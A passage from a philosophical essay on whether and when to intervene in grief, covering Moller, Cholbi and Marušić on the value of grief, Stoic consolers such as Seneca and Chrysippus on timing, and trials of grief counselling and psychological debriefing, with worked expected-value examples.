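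Even a rough half matters to the decision about treatment. In the invented example from the first section, a success saved the widow 30 units of distress and a backfire added 60, so acting paid if the probability of success, *p*, was greater than 2/3. Suppose now that half of widows are resilient, that a success saves a resilient widow only 10 units, and that a backfire still adds 60. An agent that cannot tell in the first week which kind of widow it has met expects a success to save 20 units on average. Its expected gain is

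20*p* − 60(1 − *p*) = 80*p* − 60,

and acting pays only if *p* is greater than 3/4. Waiting a few months would tell the agent much of what it needs to know, but a widow who was not going to recover would suffer in the meantime.

### Predicting one's own grief

Newly bereaved people often don't expect to recover. In *Do Reasons Expire?*, Marušić (2018) recalls that when his mother died suddenly at 55, he was convinced that pain over her death would always run through his life. But within a few weeks he was living more or less as before.

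Psychologists who study affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own feelings, have found that people overestimate how long a misfortune will hurt. Moller, citing Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, reports that academics expect failing to get tenure to ruin their happiness, but that it has very little effect in the long run. People forget how well they cope. The disappointed academic blames departmental politics, and after a few months the contrast with better times has faded. Moller doubts that bereaved people can rationalise their loss as the academic does, but they may still be helped as the contrast fades. In the first weeks a widow compares each day with vivid memories of her marriage, and later she compares it with other days alone.

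A widow who says in the first week that she will never be happy again is therefore probably wrong, though nobody knows better than she does how she feels now. This weakens Mill's claim that people know their own circumstances best, at least for circumstances a year away.

This is mostly a reason to tell her how grief usually goes, especially if she is about to accept a permanent blunting of her feelings because she thinks the pain will otherwise never stop. Onlookers make the same error. Most people assume that losing a spouse means long agony, and relatives or designers who assume this will be too eager to intervene. But the forecasts are wrong only on average, and some widows who say they will never recover are right.

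### Moller's reasons for regret

Someone might find this purely encouraging, because it means there is less misery in the world than we thought. Moller traces that response to what he calls the Adaptive Theory, on which the best reaction to a death is the one that most serves the survivor's own interests. If distress is against the survivor's interests, and people who feel little of it are no worse off later, the best reaction may be little grief or none.

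Moller rejects the objection most people think of first, that a widow who recovers in two months cannot have loved her husband much. People are just as resilient after other losses that they plainly care about, including serious injuries. They also make sacrifices for their spouses and are pained by even their minor misfortunes. This is evidence against the cynical view that caring about something means being vulnerable to its loss, and that such resilient people therefore care deeply about nothing. The better explanation is that adaptive mechanisms start to work after a death and separate concern for the person from distress at the loss, so a woman might risk her life for her husband and still not be shattered when he dies.

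Moller thinks resilience is regrettable for two other reasons. One is that it suggests we are less important to our spouses than we like to think. A baseball player is important to his team if the team would do badly without him and could not easily replace him. If our spouses would soon be as happy without us, we are not important to them in this way. Remarriage makes this worse, because someone else can take over as companion and lover, even if nobody replaces a dead husband in every respect. In a 1976 study that Moller cites, the median interval before remarriage among white people was 1.7 years for men and 3.5 for women.

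Moller's other reason is that resilience is a kind of blindness. He suggests that we perceive value partly through our emotions, much as we perceive objects partly through our senses. Psychopaths reason normally but seem unable to grasp that their victims matter, and patients whose emotions are impaired make bad choices in games of chance because bad outcomes no longer seem bad to them. A widow who feels nothing about her husband's death knows that he is dead but, on this view, no longer takes in how much she has lost. This implies that suffering a loss with distress could be better than suffering it without, which may seem odd. Moller replies that a person who lacks the distress is partly deluded about their own condition, which is undesirable for the same reason as other pleasant delusions.

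Roger Crisp asked which aspect of reality he would fail to see if he could no longer grieve. Moller would answer that he would fail to see how much the loss matters. But Moller's evidence comes from people with severe emotional deficits, whereas the resilient widow grieved intensely for weeks. Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder object that brief but intense sadness can give deep and lasting insight into a loss. If so, the widow may have understood her loss while she grieved and kept that understanding afterwards.

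For readers who remain unmoved, Moller imagines two species. The Super-resilient would risk their lives for their spouses, but when a spouse drops dead in front of them they shrug and check what is on television. The Sub-resilient feel the loss as keenly after half a century as after half an hour. Most people find the Super-resilient disturbing, which suggests that some objection to resilience has force, even if it is unclear which. The natural reply is that human beings are a healthy mean between the two. Moller answers that a mean can still have drawbacks. Courage has none of the faults of cowardice, but some means are only compromises. A parent who cares far more for her own children than for strangers may have found the best compromise and still be failing the strangers.

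He concludes that resilience may be best all things considered, and that most of us might not want much less of it, but that we should accept it uneasily. He proposes no practical change. Still, if fading grief deprives people of insight, a system that gave insight great weight would have a reason to make resilient widows grieve for longer. I doubt many people would welcome that, either because they do not value the insight very much or because they object to interference whether it adds grief or removes it.

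### Whether recovery lets the dead down

Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder reply to Moller's argument about importance by questioning the comparison with a team. A team exists to win games, so perhaps a player can matter to it only by helping it win. A husband can matter to his wife in another way, by helping to determine what kind of person she is. He may have given her a love of modern dance, or made her reconsider a conviction she had never questioned. Her happiness without him does not show that he lacked this kind of importance. Nor does a second marriage show that she valued her first husband only for companionship, since she can love two men in turn, each for his particular qualities.

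They also consider the charge that a survivor who quickly feels better has deserted the dead, because loving someone includes being saddened by her misfortunes and staying present with her. They find this charge in literature. In Robert Frost's poem "Home Burial", a mother is bitter that everyday concerns absorbed her husband so soon after their child died. C. S. Lewis felt a sort of shame as his grief for his wife began to ease.

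Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder answer that a survivor can be loyal without prolonged misery. Bonanno interviewed a woman, Karen, whose daughter died in the attacks of September 11, and who could call up seemingly endless comforting memories of her. A college student set aside quiet times to look at photographs of her dead father. Other survivors take up a dead person's causes or finish what they had begun together. This answers the charge if resilient survivors give the dead as much attention as distraught ones do, which the two philosophers assume for the sake of the comparison. Karen plainly does, but the figures on recovery do not show how many resilient people resemble her. The philosophers admit that they still feel somewhat uneasy about recovering in two or three months.

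The examples suggest that someone designing a treatment could test whether it preserves the bereaved person's loyalty. A drug would leave Karen's loyalty to her daughter intact if it let her remember her daughter without being overwhelmed, but not if it worked by making her think about her daughter less.

### Whether grief stops being fitting

Marušić raises a problem that remains even if the survivor has done nothing wrong. The reason for his grief was that his mother had died. She is still dead and he still loves her, yet he hardly grieves, and this seems to be all right. How can it be all right if his reason to grieve hasn't changed?

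He could say that he had to work and look after his children, but he thinks that is the wrong kind of reason. It shows that it was useful for him to stop grieving, and he had not been grieving because it was useful. He considers several better answers and rejects each of them:

- One is that the reasons never expire, so that everyone who recovers is making a mistake. He calls this the hardline view and rejects it as psychologically unrealistic. It would turn persistent grief, which psychiatrists treat as a disorder of sorts, into the rational response.
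- Another is that a loss matters less as it recedes, just as a stranger's loss matters less to us than our own. Imagine waking from a ten-year coma to hear that your mother died in the accident that injured you. It would be no relief to learn that the accident was ten years ago.
- Perhaps grief is a healing process, and the reasons run out when it is complete. But a mourner thinks about the person who died, and to think about her own healing is to turn away from what her grief is about.
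- Perhaps grief is a kind of work. A gardener removes her reasons for weeding by weeding, but grieving does not remove the reason for grief, and mourners do not look forward to the end of it as an accomplishment.

Marušić concludes that reasons for grief expire, but that we cannot make sense of why. A mourner sees her loss, and can also see her grief as a process that will end, but she cannot combine the two points of view.

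The coma case suggests that having grieved makes it all right to grieve less, and that the passage of ten years alone does not. Oded Na'aman defends a view of this kind, on which grief becomes less rational the longer it lasts. If he is right, a widow whose grief a drug prevented on the first day still has all her reasons to grieve, like the coma patient, whereas a widow who mourned for six months has fewer. So even if Menand's pill produced exactly the mood that time would have produced, that mood might be fitting only in the widow who had mourned.

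Schönherr argues that this debate mixes two arguments. In the first, grief is fitting because you loved someone who then died, and since these facts about the past never change, grief seems to be fitting for ever. In the second, grief is fitting only while you still love the person, so it can become less fitting as love fades. The complaint is then just that grief usually fades faster than love. Research on resilience supports that complaint but has no bearing on the first argument, which would be just as strong or weak if everyone mourned for fifty years. The first argument is also incomplete, because grieving might itself remove the reasons to grieve, as Na'aman thinks. Schönherr does not decide between the two arguments. He attributes to Marušić the conclusion that grief is fitting for ever, which is hard to reconcile with Marušić's explicit rejection of the hardline view.

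If, as the second argument claims, grief is fitting only while love lasts, a system designed to make people's emotions fitting could remove a widow's grief and then make its absence fitting by removing her love too. Anyone who thinks this is worse than removing only her grief must think that something besides fittingness matters.

Tillman, in a doctoral dissertation that Moller supervised, compares grief to a fire that dies down and rekindles rather than simply fading. A man whose father died when he was a teenager may feel melancholy on the anniversary, or a pang when he finds an old photograph in the basement. Tillman counts these as the same grief returning, because they are about the same loss. One could also call them new episodes of sadness, and much of the disagreement would then be about words. But the pattern is familiar, and researchers who interview people at long intervals could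 easily miss it. If Tillman is right, a widow whose mood is back to normal has not finished grieving, and a treatment that permanently prevented these pangs would remove later returns of her grief as well as the first hard months.

### Cholbi on what grief can teach

An emotion can be fitting without benefiting anyone, so none of this shows that a widow is better off for grieving. Cholbi (2018), in *Regret, Resilience, and the Nature of Grief*, argues that grief offers the bereaved self-knowledge.

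Cholbi starts by observing that grief is a process involving many emotions, including sadness, anger, anxiety and sometimes joy. When we are afraid, we have usually settled whether something is dangerous, but in grief we keep returning to a loss we do not yet understand. Cholbi concludes that grief is a form of attention to the relationship with the dead person, which cannot continue on its old terms. Because people build their plans and their sense of themselves around such relationships, working out new terms leads them to examine what they care about.

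His example is a woman who became a doctor to imitate a parent. When the parent dies, she may realise that she was seeking approval she can no longer get, or she may decide that medicine was a good choice made for a poor reason. What angers or depresses her is evidence of what she values.

Cholbi thinks resilience is regrettable only when grieving ends without the self-knowledge it could have given, so the length of the suffering matters much less than Moller supposes. Someone whose relationship with the dead person was open and mature may have little to work out and simply miss them. Cholbi also has reservations about Smuts's claim that resilience is regrettable because it is a "death of self". He thinks healthy grieving keeps the attachment but changes its terms.

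Marušić objects that grief is about the person who died, and that the relationship only explains why a son has more reason to grieve than a stranger does. Cholbi could concede this and still claim that grief can bring self-knowledge, because grieving for a parent might teach someone about herself whatever the grief is about. But he grants that divorce or estrangement can teach the same things, and that many people grieve without learning them. He also assumes without argument that self-knowledge is good. An objective-list theorist can easily accept this, but a preference theorist will ask whether the widow wants self-knowledge, and a hedonist whether it will make her happier.

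Cholbi's view allows for treatment. A widow who has not slept for a week is unlikely to be learning much about herself, and something that let her sleep might help. But a drug that flattened all her emotions would remove both her pain and the evidence about herself that her emotions provide.

### From fitting grief to leaving it alone

Grief can be fitting without being good for the griever, and even if it is good for the griever, it doesn't follow that nobody else may remove it. Schönherr mentions a mother who has just lost her husband and has children to look after. Her grief is fitting, but she may have overriding reasons to grieve less, and it may be doing her nothing but harm. One could add fitting emotions to the objective list of things that are good for a person, but that would need its own argument.

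Suppose Cholbi is right, and grief is good for a bereaved woman because she would learn about herself from it. She might still decide that she would rather sleep than know herself better, and ask a doctor for relief. Giving her that relief would take away something good for her without wronging her, and refusing it for the sake of her self-knowledge could be paternalistic.

A ban on interference does not depend on either of the other claims. A widow may have learned all she can from her grief, and her reasons for it may have expired, if reasons do expire. Mill would say that she is still entitled to refuse treatment, because the decision is hers whether or not her grief is of any use to her.

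## Stoic consolers who waited before they spoke

The Stoics, whose school Zeno founded in Athens around 300 BC, would have rejected every defence of grief described so far. They thought grief rests on a false judgement and does the griever no good, so she loses nothing by being rid of it. Yet Chrysippus, who led the school later in the third century BC, and Seneca, a Roman Stoic of the first century AD, both thought it a mistake to console people while their grief was fresh, because this could make it worse.

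### Grief as two judgements

The Roman statesman Cicero, in *Tusculan Disputations*, sets out the theory at length, although he did not commit himself to any one school. The Stoics, Cicero reports, defined grief as a recent opinion that some evil is present, at which it seems right for the mind to shrink and be dejected. On this account a grieving widow has made two judgements:

1. Something bad has happened to her.
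2. It is right for her to be distressed about it.

The Stoics held that only moral failings are truly bad. A husband's death doesn't make his widow a worse person, so they thought she was wrong to judge it bad. They allowed a wise person calm, rational versions of desire, joy and fear, but no version of grief, because they thought nothing bad is present in a wise person's life.

Most of Cicero's evidence concerns the second judgement. Mourners who catch themselves being cheerful go back to lamenting and blame themselves for the lapse. Parents punish children who are playful during mourning. When Pompey was fatally wounded, his friends were too busy urging on the rowers and escaping to grieve, and they began to lament only when they reached Tyre. Cicero concludes that grief is voluntary. The delay in Pompey's case doesn't establish this, because fear can postpone an emotion that nobody has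 chosen to feel. The mourners' self-reproach is better evidence. It suggests that some of their distress comes from believing that they owe it to somebody.

Cicero also knew a version of Marušić's puzzle. If the loss and the mourner are the same, he asks, how can the grief change? He answers that the mourner, by thinking about the loss daily, comes to see that there was no real evil in it. This explains why grief fades without supposing that the reasons for it expire, but it implies that people who recover have changed their minds about the death, and many of them would still call it terrible. The Stoics could also appeal to the word "recent". They counted an opinion as recent for as long as it kept its force, which is how Artemisia, the widow of King Mausolus, could grieve until she died of it. But if an opinion's force is the only measure of whether it is recent, saying that grief fades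 when the opinion stops being recent explains very little.

### What a consoler could say

If grief consists of judgements, a consoler can treat it by argument. Cicero lists the approaches of different philosophers, which would sound something like this to the widow:

| Philosopher or school | The argument | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanthes, a Stoic | Your husband's death is not an evil | The first judgement |
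| The Peripatetics, Aristotle's followers | It is an evil, but not a great one | The size of the evil in the first judgement |
| The Cyrenaics | You had reason to expect it | The shock, which makes the evil seem greater |
| Epicurus | Think about the good things instead | Neither judgement; it redirects her attention |
| Chrysippus | You have no duty to grieve | The second judgement |

Cicero criticises several of these consolations. Only a wise person could accept Cleanthes's argument, and a wise person needs no comfort. The argument also fails on the Stoics' own terms when someone is upset about a real moral failing. Alcibiades wept when Socrates convinced him that he was no better than a porter, and he begged Socrates to make him virtuous, and he was right that something bad was present.

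Chrysippus's approach avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on whether the loss was bad. In book 4, Cicero recommends this general strategy, using the example of a man who grieves because he is poor. A consoler who argues that nobody ought to grieve about anything can still succeed even if the man can't be convinced that poverty is no evil. But Cicero thinks that Chrysippus's method, though sound, is hard to use on people in distress, since few of them will believe that they are grieving only because they think they should.

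Cicero says that people in deep grief had reportedly borne it worse after hearing that everyone suffers. The sceptic Carneades had criticised Chrysippus for approving of verses on that theme, because it is itself sad that everyone has so cruel a fate. Cicero disagrees and thinks the reminder greatly relieves grief, but he advises the consoler to describe how sensible people bore such losses, not how people in general did.

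### Why they waited

Chrysippus opposed treating disturbances of the mind while they were fresh. His advice survives in a remark by Cicero, who went against it. Cicero's daughter Tullia had died in childbirth, and he had given up public business and left Rome. In the middle of his grief, he wrote himself a book of consolation that combined every argument he could find. He admits that he "committed a violence on nature" in the hope that such a strong medicine would overcome his great grief, though he was treating himself and had consented to it.

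Seneca was in exile on Corsica from AD 41 to 49, and his mother, Helvia, heard the news of it less than three weeks after burying his young son. In *Consolatio ad Helviam 1-7* (translated 1997), Seneca tells her that he often wanted to write but held back, in case consolation inflamed a grief that was still raw. In illness too, he says, "nothing is more harmful than premature treatment", so he waited for time to soften her grief enough to be treated. An older translation, Standard Ebooks' *To Helvia, on Consolation*, has him afraid that he would "add fuel" to her grief.

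Seneca regards Helvia's grief as a problem to solve, and he is waiting for the right moment. The Marginalian (2017) misreads the passage as making the attractive claim that grief should be grieved and not treated at once as a problem to solve. Once Seneca thinks Helvia is ready, he promises "cautery and the knife" and deliberately reminds her of every earlier bereavement, so that she will be ashamed to give in to one more wound after surviving so much. He says that he means to conquer her grief, not to cheat it.

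Helvia's case is easier than the widow's in one respect, because Seneca, the man she is grieving for, is alive and can write to her. She grieves partly because she imagines that he is miserable, and he can tell her that he is not. If she believes him, she has corrected a factual mistake, which a preference theorist can welcome as readily as a Stoic.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting can also do harm. In *To Marcia, on Consolation*, Seneca writes to a woman who is still grieving intensely three years after her son's death. He wishes he had tried to cure her at the start, when milder remedies might have worked, since fresh wounds heal more easily than ulcerated ones. He also uses a medical comparison to justify his delay to Helvia, but neither comparison is evidence about grief.

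The two letters don't quite contradict each other. Even in the letter to Marcia, Seneca says he would not try to dry a mother's eyes on the day of her son's burial. He may have thought consolation worked best after the first shock but before grief became a habit. But he also tells Marcia that Livia, the wife of the emperor Augustus, turned to the philosopher Areus when her grief for her son Drusus was new and at its worst, and said he did her a great deal of good. Livia had sought consolation, so arguments may inflame fresh grief mainly when the griever has not asked for them, though her testimony alone can't establish this.

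Seneca shows no such caution in *On Grief for Lost Friends*, the sixty-third of his letters to Lucilius. Lucilius's friend Flaccus has died, and Seneca tells him to stop grieving as soon as possible. He allows tears but not wailing, and writes, "You have buried one whom you loved; look about for someone to love." He says a man whose only tunic has been stolen would be a fool to lament instead of finding something to put over his shoulders. The comparison works only if a friend is valuable for what he provides, as a tunic is for its warmth. Seneca doesn't consistently believe that, since he also says the thought of his dead friends is sweet to him and that he has lost them as if he had them still.

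Seneca does not wait in Letter 99, which encloses a reprimand to Marullus, a man who has lost a small son. He suggests that someone truly stricken by a great loss should be left alone at least until the first outpouring of grief is over, but that people who have chosen to mourn should be corrected at once. He puts Marullus in the second group, and Graver (2023), in *The Weeping Wise*, calls the letter's position unusually rigorous because Seneca tells Marullus not to grieve at all. Letter 63 fits the same distinction. Seneca accepts there that even a nearly perfect person would feel a sting at a friend's death, and he is impatient only with people who parade their sorrow to prove that they loved.

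This policy requires the consoler to know which kind of mourner he is dealing with, but Seneca had only a report that Marullus was taking the death badly. If he misjudged Marullus, he scolded a stricken father. Seneca knew that someone who accepts the Stoic arguments can still be overwhelmed, because he had wept so much for his friend Annaeus Serenus that he lists himself among people overcome by grief.

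### Waiting without valuing grief

An agent that sees nothing good in an unhappy state may still have reason to leave it alone, if acting now is likely to backfire and acting later is less so. The invented example from the first section shows how this works. There the expected gain from acting at once was 90*p* − 60, where *p* is the chance of success. Suppose that in the first week *p* is 0.6. Acting then has an expected gain of −6. Suppose that after two months the chance has risen to 0.9, but that a success now saves only 20 units of distress instead of 30, because she has already suffered the other 10. A backfire still adds 60, so the expected gain from acting at that point is

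0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 60 = 12,

so the agent should wait and then act. It should act in the first week only if 90*p* − 60 is more than 12, which means that *p* must be above 4/5. This is stricter than the earlier threshold of 2/3, because the agent is now comparing immediate action with a better opportunity later, and not merely with doing nothing.

If the treatment is certain to work at either time, acting at once saves 30 units and waiting saves 20, so there is no longer a reason to delay. An agent that waited only for fear of doing harm would now act at once, but someone who thinks that grief is fitting, or that the widow can learn from it, might still hesitate. Without that certainty, they might both wait in the first week, so an agent's restraint is poor evidence that it sees any value in grief.

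A Stoic could refuse to hand out Menand's pill on the first day without attaching any value to grief, because he values correct judgement, which the pill doesn't supply. A hedonist has no such reason to refuse. The pill avoids the danger of inflaming the grief, but a drug that removed the weeping and sleeplessness would leave the widow believing that something terrible had happened and that she ought to be distressed. By Stoic standards she would still be in error. Seneca also cares how grief ends. He calls growing tired of sorrow the most shameful cure for it, and would rather Lucilius gave up his grief than waited for it to fade.

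The Stoic objection does not extend to argument, however forceful. Before giving Marcia the examples of famous women, Seneca remarks that some people are moved less by reason than by celebrated names, which dazzle the mind and destroy its "power of free judgment". A letter is ordinarily the kind of persuasion Mill allowed, since its reader can put it down, but one written to overpower the reader's judgement is closer to interference. It is also an odd method for the Stoics, who wanted people to see the truth for themselves.

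### Danaher's milder version

John Danaher, a philosopher whose sister had recently died, defends a moderate form of the Stoic view in *The Badness of Grief* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018). He answers the objection, which he calls the Inhumanity Critique, that a person who minimised grief would miss the joys of attachment and intimacy. He replies first that Seneca and the Daoist sage Zhuangzi, who both counselled against grief, had close attachments and grieved themselves. Danaher prefers to conclude that they were advising moderation, though a critic could say that they had only failed to follow their own advice.

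His other arguments are about what excessive grief does:

- It comes partly from treating death as a rupture in an otherwise stable world. Someone who had really absorbed the fact that everything passes would be less shocked by it.
- It takes people away from those who need them. When Danaher learned that his sister was ill, he put off speaking to her for a few days because he could not face it, and after she died he failed to keep promises to other people.
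- Other people's expectations make it worse, since mourners worry that they are not crying enough or not recovering properly.

If some grief is acceptable, as Danaher grants, even a perfectly safe treatment should not remove all of it, so risk is not the only reason for restraint. His first argument also favours a different intervention, practice in accepting that people die. Nobody can absorb that fact in the week after a funeral, so the time to practise is years earlier, when the person is calm enough to decide whether she wants to. Danaher isn't sure that this works. He mentions a study that found devout Buddhists were very anxious about death even though they accept that there is no lasting self, but the study did not look at grief.

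The argument about duties gives a reason to act sooner for the sake of others, so acting on it would not be purely paternalistic. Danaher concedes that the Stoic view, taken too far, would replace one set of expectations with another. For example, a widow whose friends follow the advice in Letter 63 may worry that she is crying too much.

In a companion post on Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher writes that he revisits certain memories of his sister hoping they will make him sad, and that he is frustrated that they are losing their effect. He has a good deal of sympathy with the case against grief, but he still wants to feel some. A consoler who looked only at his distress would want to remove grief that he was trying to keep.

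### Whether a loss is a mistake

Many people will feel that consoling the widow by argument is insulting, however well timed. Her husband has died, and the consoler is treating her as if she had made an error.

This objection to Cleanthes seems right. The widow has no reason to agree that her husband's death is not an evil unless she accepts that only moral failings are bad, and all three main modern theories of welfare can count his death as a loss to her. If Cleanthes persuaded her, he would be replacing a true belief with a false one, even if he had waited until she was calm enough to be persuaded.

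Chrysippus's argument is harder to dismiss, because the widow can be right that her loss is terrible and still be wrong that she is obliged to be miserable about it. A philosopher who thinks grief is fitting can agree, since an emotion can be merited without being a duty. Some mourners do seem to believe they have such a duty. If the widow laughs at something in the second month and then feels ashamed, it may help her to hear that she has done nothing wrong. But the argument doesn't apply if she misses her husband and has never thought she owed it to anyone to grieve.

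## Trials of grief counselling and grief treatment

Seneca and Chrysippus, relying only on their own experience, expected early consolation to make grief worse. In *Mourning and Melancholia* (1917), Sigmund Freud expected much the same of medical treatment. He observed that although mourning seriously disrupts a person's ordinary life, it never occurs to us to treat it as an illness. We trust that time will end it, he wrote, and "we look upon any interference with it as useless or even harmful".

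Freud was describing a common attitude and offered no evidence for it in that passage. Controlled trials, in which some mourners get help and others don't, can test whether interference is useless or harmful. Researchers learn little from following only people who have had counselling, because most bereaved people improve within months with or without it.

### The 38 per cent figure

Around the year 2000, many psychologists came to believe that trials had proved Freud right. The main source was a 1999 doctoral dissertation by Barry Fortner at the University of Memphis. According to *Is Bereavement Counseling the Victim of a Statistic* (2012), a post on a history of psychiatry website, Fortner concluded that about 38% of grieving clients would have done better without treatment. The psychologist Robert Neimeyer used the result in a widely cited 2000 article, where he called grief counselling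 typically ineffective and perhaps even harmful, at least for people grieving normally. Relias Media's *Timeline* reports that a news magazine then repeated the figure, telling readers that four in ten bereaved people would have been better off without counselling.

If the backfire rate were 38%, treating the widow in the first section's invented example would have a 62% chance of success, which is below the threshold of 2/3. The expected gain from treating her would be 90 × 0.62 − 60, or about −4 units.

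A trial cannot directly show how many people a treatment harmed. It compares the average outcomes of the treated and untreated groups, but since nobody is in both groups, it doesn't show which individuals would have been better off in the other one. Fortner tried to estimate how many people were harmed from how widely the outcomes varied. If counselling helps some people and harms others, outcomes should be more spread out in the treated group than in the untreated one.

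To illustrate this kind of inference with invented figures, suppose that untreated mourners' scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, treated mourners' scores have a standard deviation of 11, and treated mourners do 1.3 points better on average. If the effect of counselling is unrelated to how well people would have done anyway, its variance is 11² − 10² = 21, and its standard deviation is √21, or about 4.6. If the effects also follow a normal curve, counselling harmed the people whose effect was more than 1.3 / 4.6 = 0.28 standard deviations below the average, which is about 39% of those treated, even though it helped on average.

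Larson and Hoyt (2007), in *What has become of grief counseling?*, criticised both the calculation and how others had used it. The analysis covered only ten outcome studies, and neither the method nor the findings had been peer reviewed. Their main statistical objection was that the method ignores sampling error. With 25 people in each of the invented groups, chance alone would often make the two standard deviations differ by more than 1. A treatment that helped every person by exactly 1.3 points could therefore produce the same 39%.

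Fortner later told Larson that the formula printed in the dissertation had a misprint that reversed the sign of a crucial quantity. In the invented example, that mistake would turn 39% into 61%. The misprint suggests that nobody who repeated the 38% had tried to reproduce it from the formula, though Fortner's own calculation may still have been correct.

The American Psychological Association later had experts review the method. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Hoyt worked, they agreed unanimously that it was fatally flawed. Bonanno and Lilienfeld (2008), in *Let's Be Realistic*, complained that Larson and Hoyt had not said what the reviewers were told or which flaws they found, and thought it unwise to disregard the warning before a fuller review. Their caution is a reason to keep looking for harm, but not to believe the estimate. With only a bad estimate, we don't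 know how many people counselling harms, and the true figure could be 5% or 38%.

Bonanno and Lilienfeld had a stronger case on whether counselling is useless. They compared four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials. Meta-analyses usually report an effect size, the difference between the treated and untreated averages divided by the standard deviation, so 0 means no difference. Fortner found an overall effect of 0.13, and two others found 0.11 for adults and 0.14 for children. The fourth, co-written by Hoyt, found 0.43, but even that paper described the effect as small beside the 0.80 typical of psychotherapy for other problems. If outcomes are normally distributed, an effect of 0.13 means that a randomly chosen counselled mourner has about a 54% chance of being better off than a randomly chosen uncounselled one, compared with about 71% for an effect of 0.80.

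They also mentioned one actual sign of harm that Larson and Hoyt had left out. Two studies of counselling that included social activities had an average effect of −0.35, meaning the treated mourners did worse. But two studies are few, and the overall result for counselling was closer to Freud's "useless" than to his "harmful".

### Debriefing after trauma

The clearest examples of possible harm come from a different treatment, psychological debriefing. This is a structured conversation soon after a frightening event, in which a counsellor takes the person through what happened and how it felt, and explains what reactions to expect. By the 1990s, organisations were routinely offering it after accidents and disasters to try to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder.

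Jonathan Bisson and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 133 adults who had been in hospital with burns to a single debriefing session, alone or with a partner, or to no intervention. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed group had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 9% of the others. The result suggests that debriefing did serious harm, but despite randomisation, the debriefed patients had worse burns and more symptoms to begin with. Both predicted a worse outcome, so they may explain some of the difference.

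Richard Mayou and colleagues (2000) followed up people admitted to hospital after road accidents, some of whom had been randomly assigned to a debriefing of about an hour within a day or two. After three years, the debriefed group had more psychiatric symptoms, more pain, more anxiety about travelling as a passenger and more trouble with daily functioning. People who had been badly troubled by intrusive memories at the start mostly recovered without debriefing, but stayed troubled if they had received it. The trial was small, however, and had lost many participants by then.

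Defenders of debriefing replied that its inventors had designed it for groups of emergency workers, as one part of a longer programme, and that these trials tested something else. They may be right, but hospitals and employers widely used the short version for individuals. A Cochrane review of the trials by Suzanna Rose and colleagues (2002) found no evidence that single sessions prevented post-traumatic stress disorder, and concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop.

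Neither trial was about bereavement, so they cannot show that talking to a widow in her first week will harm her. They do show that a plausible, well-meant conversation lasting an hour might leave people worse off for years, even if they are grateful for it. Mayou's result also counts against giving early help to whoever seems most upset, because those were the people debriefing seemed to harm. High distress two days after an accident is common and often passes, so it is much weaker evidence that someone needs treatment than high distress a year after a death.

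### Who benefits from counselling

Currier, Neimeyer and Berman (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Bereaved Persons*, pooled 61 controlled studies, many more than the earlier meta-analyses. (Neimeyer was the same psychologist who had made the 38% figure well known.) Overall, counselling had a small effect immediately afterwards and no statistically significant effect at follow-up. But the results were quite different when they divided the studies according to whom the counsellors had set out to help:

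- Help offered to anyone bereaved had no significant effect, either at the end or later.
- Help for people at high risk, such as those bereaved by a violent death, had an effect of 0.14 at the end of treatment.
- Help for people who were already having marked difficulties had an effect of 0.53 at the end and 0.58 at follow-up.

These figures come from *The Efficacy of Bereavement Interventions* (Avis, Missler and colleagues, 2025), a review of 33 earlier reviews. It describes the effects as changes within the treated groups, which is odd because Currier and colleagues reviewed controlled studies. For the last group, a treated mourner has about a 65% chance of doing better than an untreated one.

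Currier and colleagues attributed the poor results for general counselling partly to the tendency of mourners who received no counselling to improve on their own. To show a benefit, the counselled mourners had to improve faster than people who were already recovering. On this explanation, the counselling was not necessarily bad, because most of the people who received it needed little help.

A 2011 meta-analysis of randomised trials by Wittouck and colleagues found the same pattern. Avis and colleagues report that, in this meta-analysis, treatment for severe, lasting grief reduced symptoms by 0.53 standard deviations at the end of treatment and by 1.38 at follow-up, while attempts to prevent such grief had almost no effect at either point. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination warned in its assessment of the paper that few of the treatment studies had reported any follow-up, so the 1.38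 figure is much less reliable than it appears.

Not every review agrees. A 2013 review found that cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits, had no significant effect on severe grief. Another, on people bereaved by suicide, found some evidence that help worked for ordinary grief but little that it worked for severe grief. Avis and colleagues judged 25 of the 33 reviews they examined to be of critically low quality, and noticed that the better reviews tended to draw more cautious conclusions. Only one of the seven reviews that supported counselling without reservation was limited to controlled studies. A review of treatments for bereaved children found an effect of 0.35 in studies with a control group and 0.49 in studies without one. Some of the difference is probably recovery that would have happened anyway.

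The largest recent review is more encouraging. Ahluwalia, Bandini and Maglione (2026), in *Care of Bereaved Persons*, and their co-authors found 169 randomised trials, and judged that there was moderately strong evidence for individual psychotherapy. Wong and Dowling (2026), in *Psychotherapy identified as most effective treatment for grief*, report the main figures:

| Help and outcome | Change in standard deviations | Number of trials |
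|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy, symptoms of grief disorder | −1.01 | 20 |
| Psychotherapy, general grief | −0.55 | 14 |
| Psychotherapy, depression | −0.71 | 29 |
| Expert-led support groups, depression | −0.39 | 12 |
| Expert-led support groups, symptoms of grief disorder | −0.14 (no clear effect) | 4 |

Negative numbers here mean fewer symptoms. The first number is equivalent to about 11 points on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 76. The psychotherapy results held up when the reviewers excluded the trials most likely to be biased, which made up nearly half of all the trials. Peer support brought no clinical improvement, and writing, music and art therapy had no significant effect on grief or depression.

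General grief improved by half a standard deviation in those trials. This would support counselling everybody only if the participants were typical mourners, but people who enrol in a trial of psychotherapy have usually decided that they want help. One psychiatrist who rated the review for other clinicians complained that it lumps normal and pathological grief together, and asked why anyone should treat normal grief.

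Whether mourners asked for help may itself affect how well treatment works. Bonanno and Lilienfeld note that trials restricted to mourners who had sought treatment showed much larger effects than other trials. These mourners were probably also more distressed, so the larger effects could be due to wanting treatment or to needing it. In either case, offering help and letting people decide whether to accept it will tend to reach those who benefit. Mill would also recommend making the offer, for reasons that don't depend on the trial results.

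All these trials measured symptoms. According to an editorial published with the 2026 review (described in Medical Dialogues' *Psychotherapy emerges as top treatment for grief, review finds*), many essential parts of caring for bereaved people remain understudied. A peer support group that leaves its members' grief scores unchanged may still give them somewhere to go and people who know what to say. A hedonist would ask whether members enjoy the group, and a preference theorist whether they want it, but a grief questionnaire doesn't measure either.

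### When grief counts as a disorder

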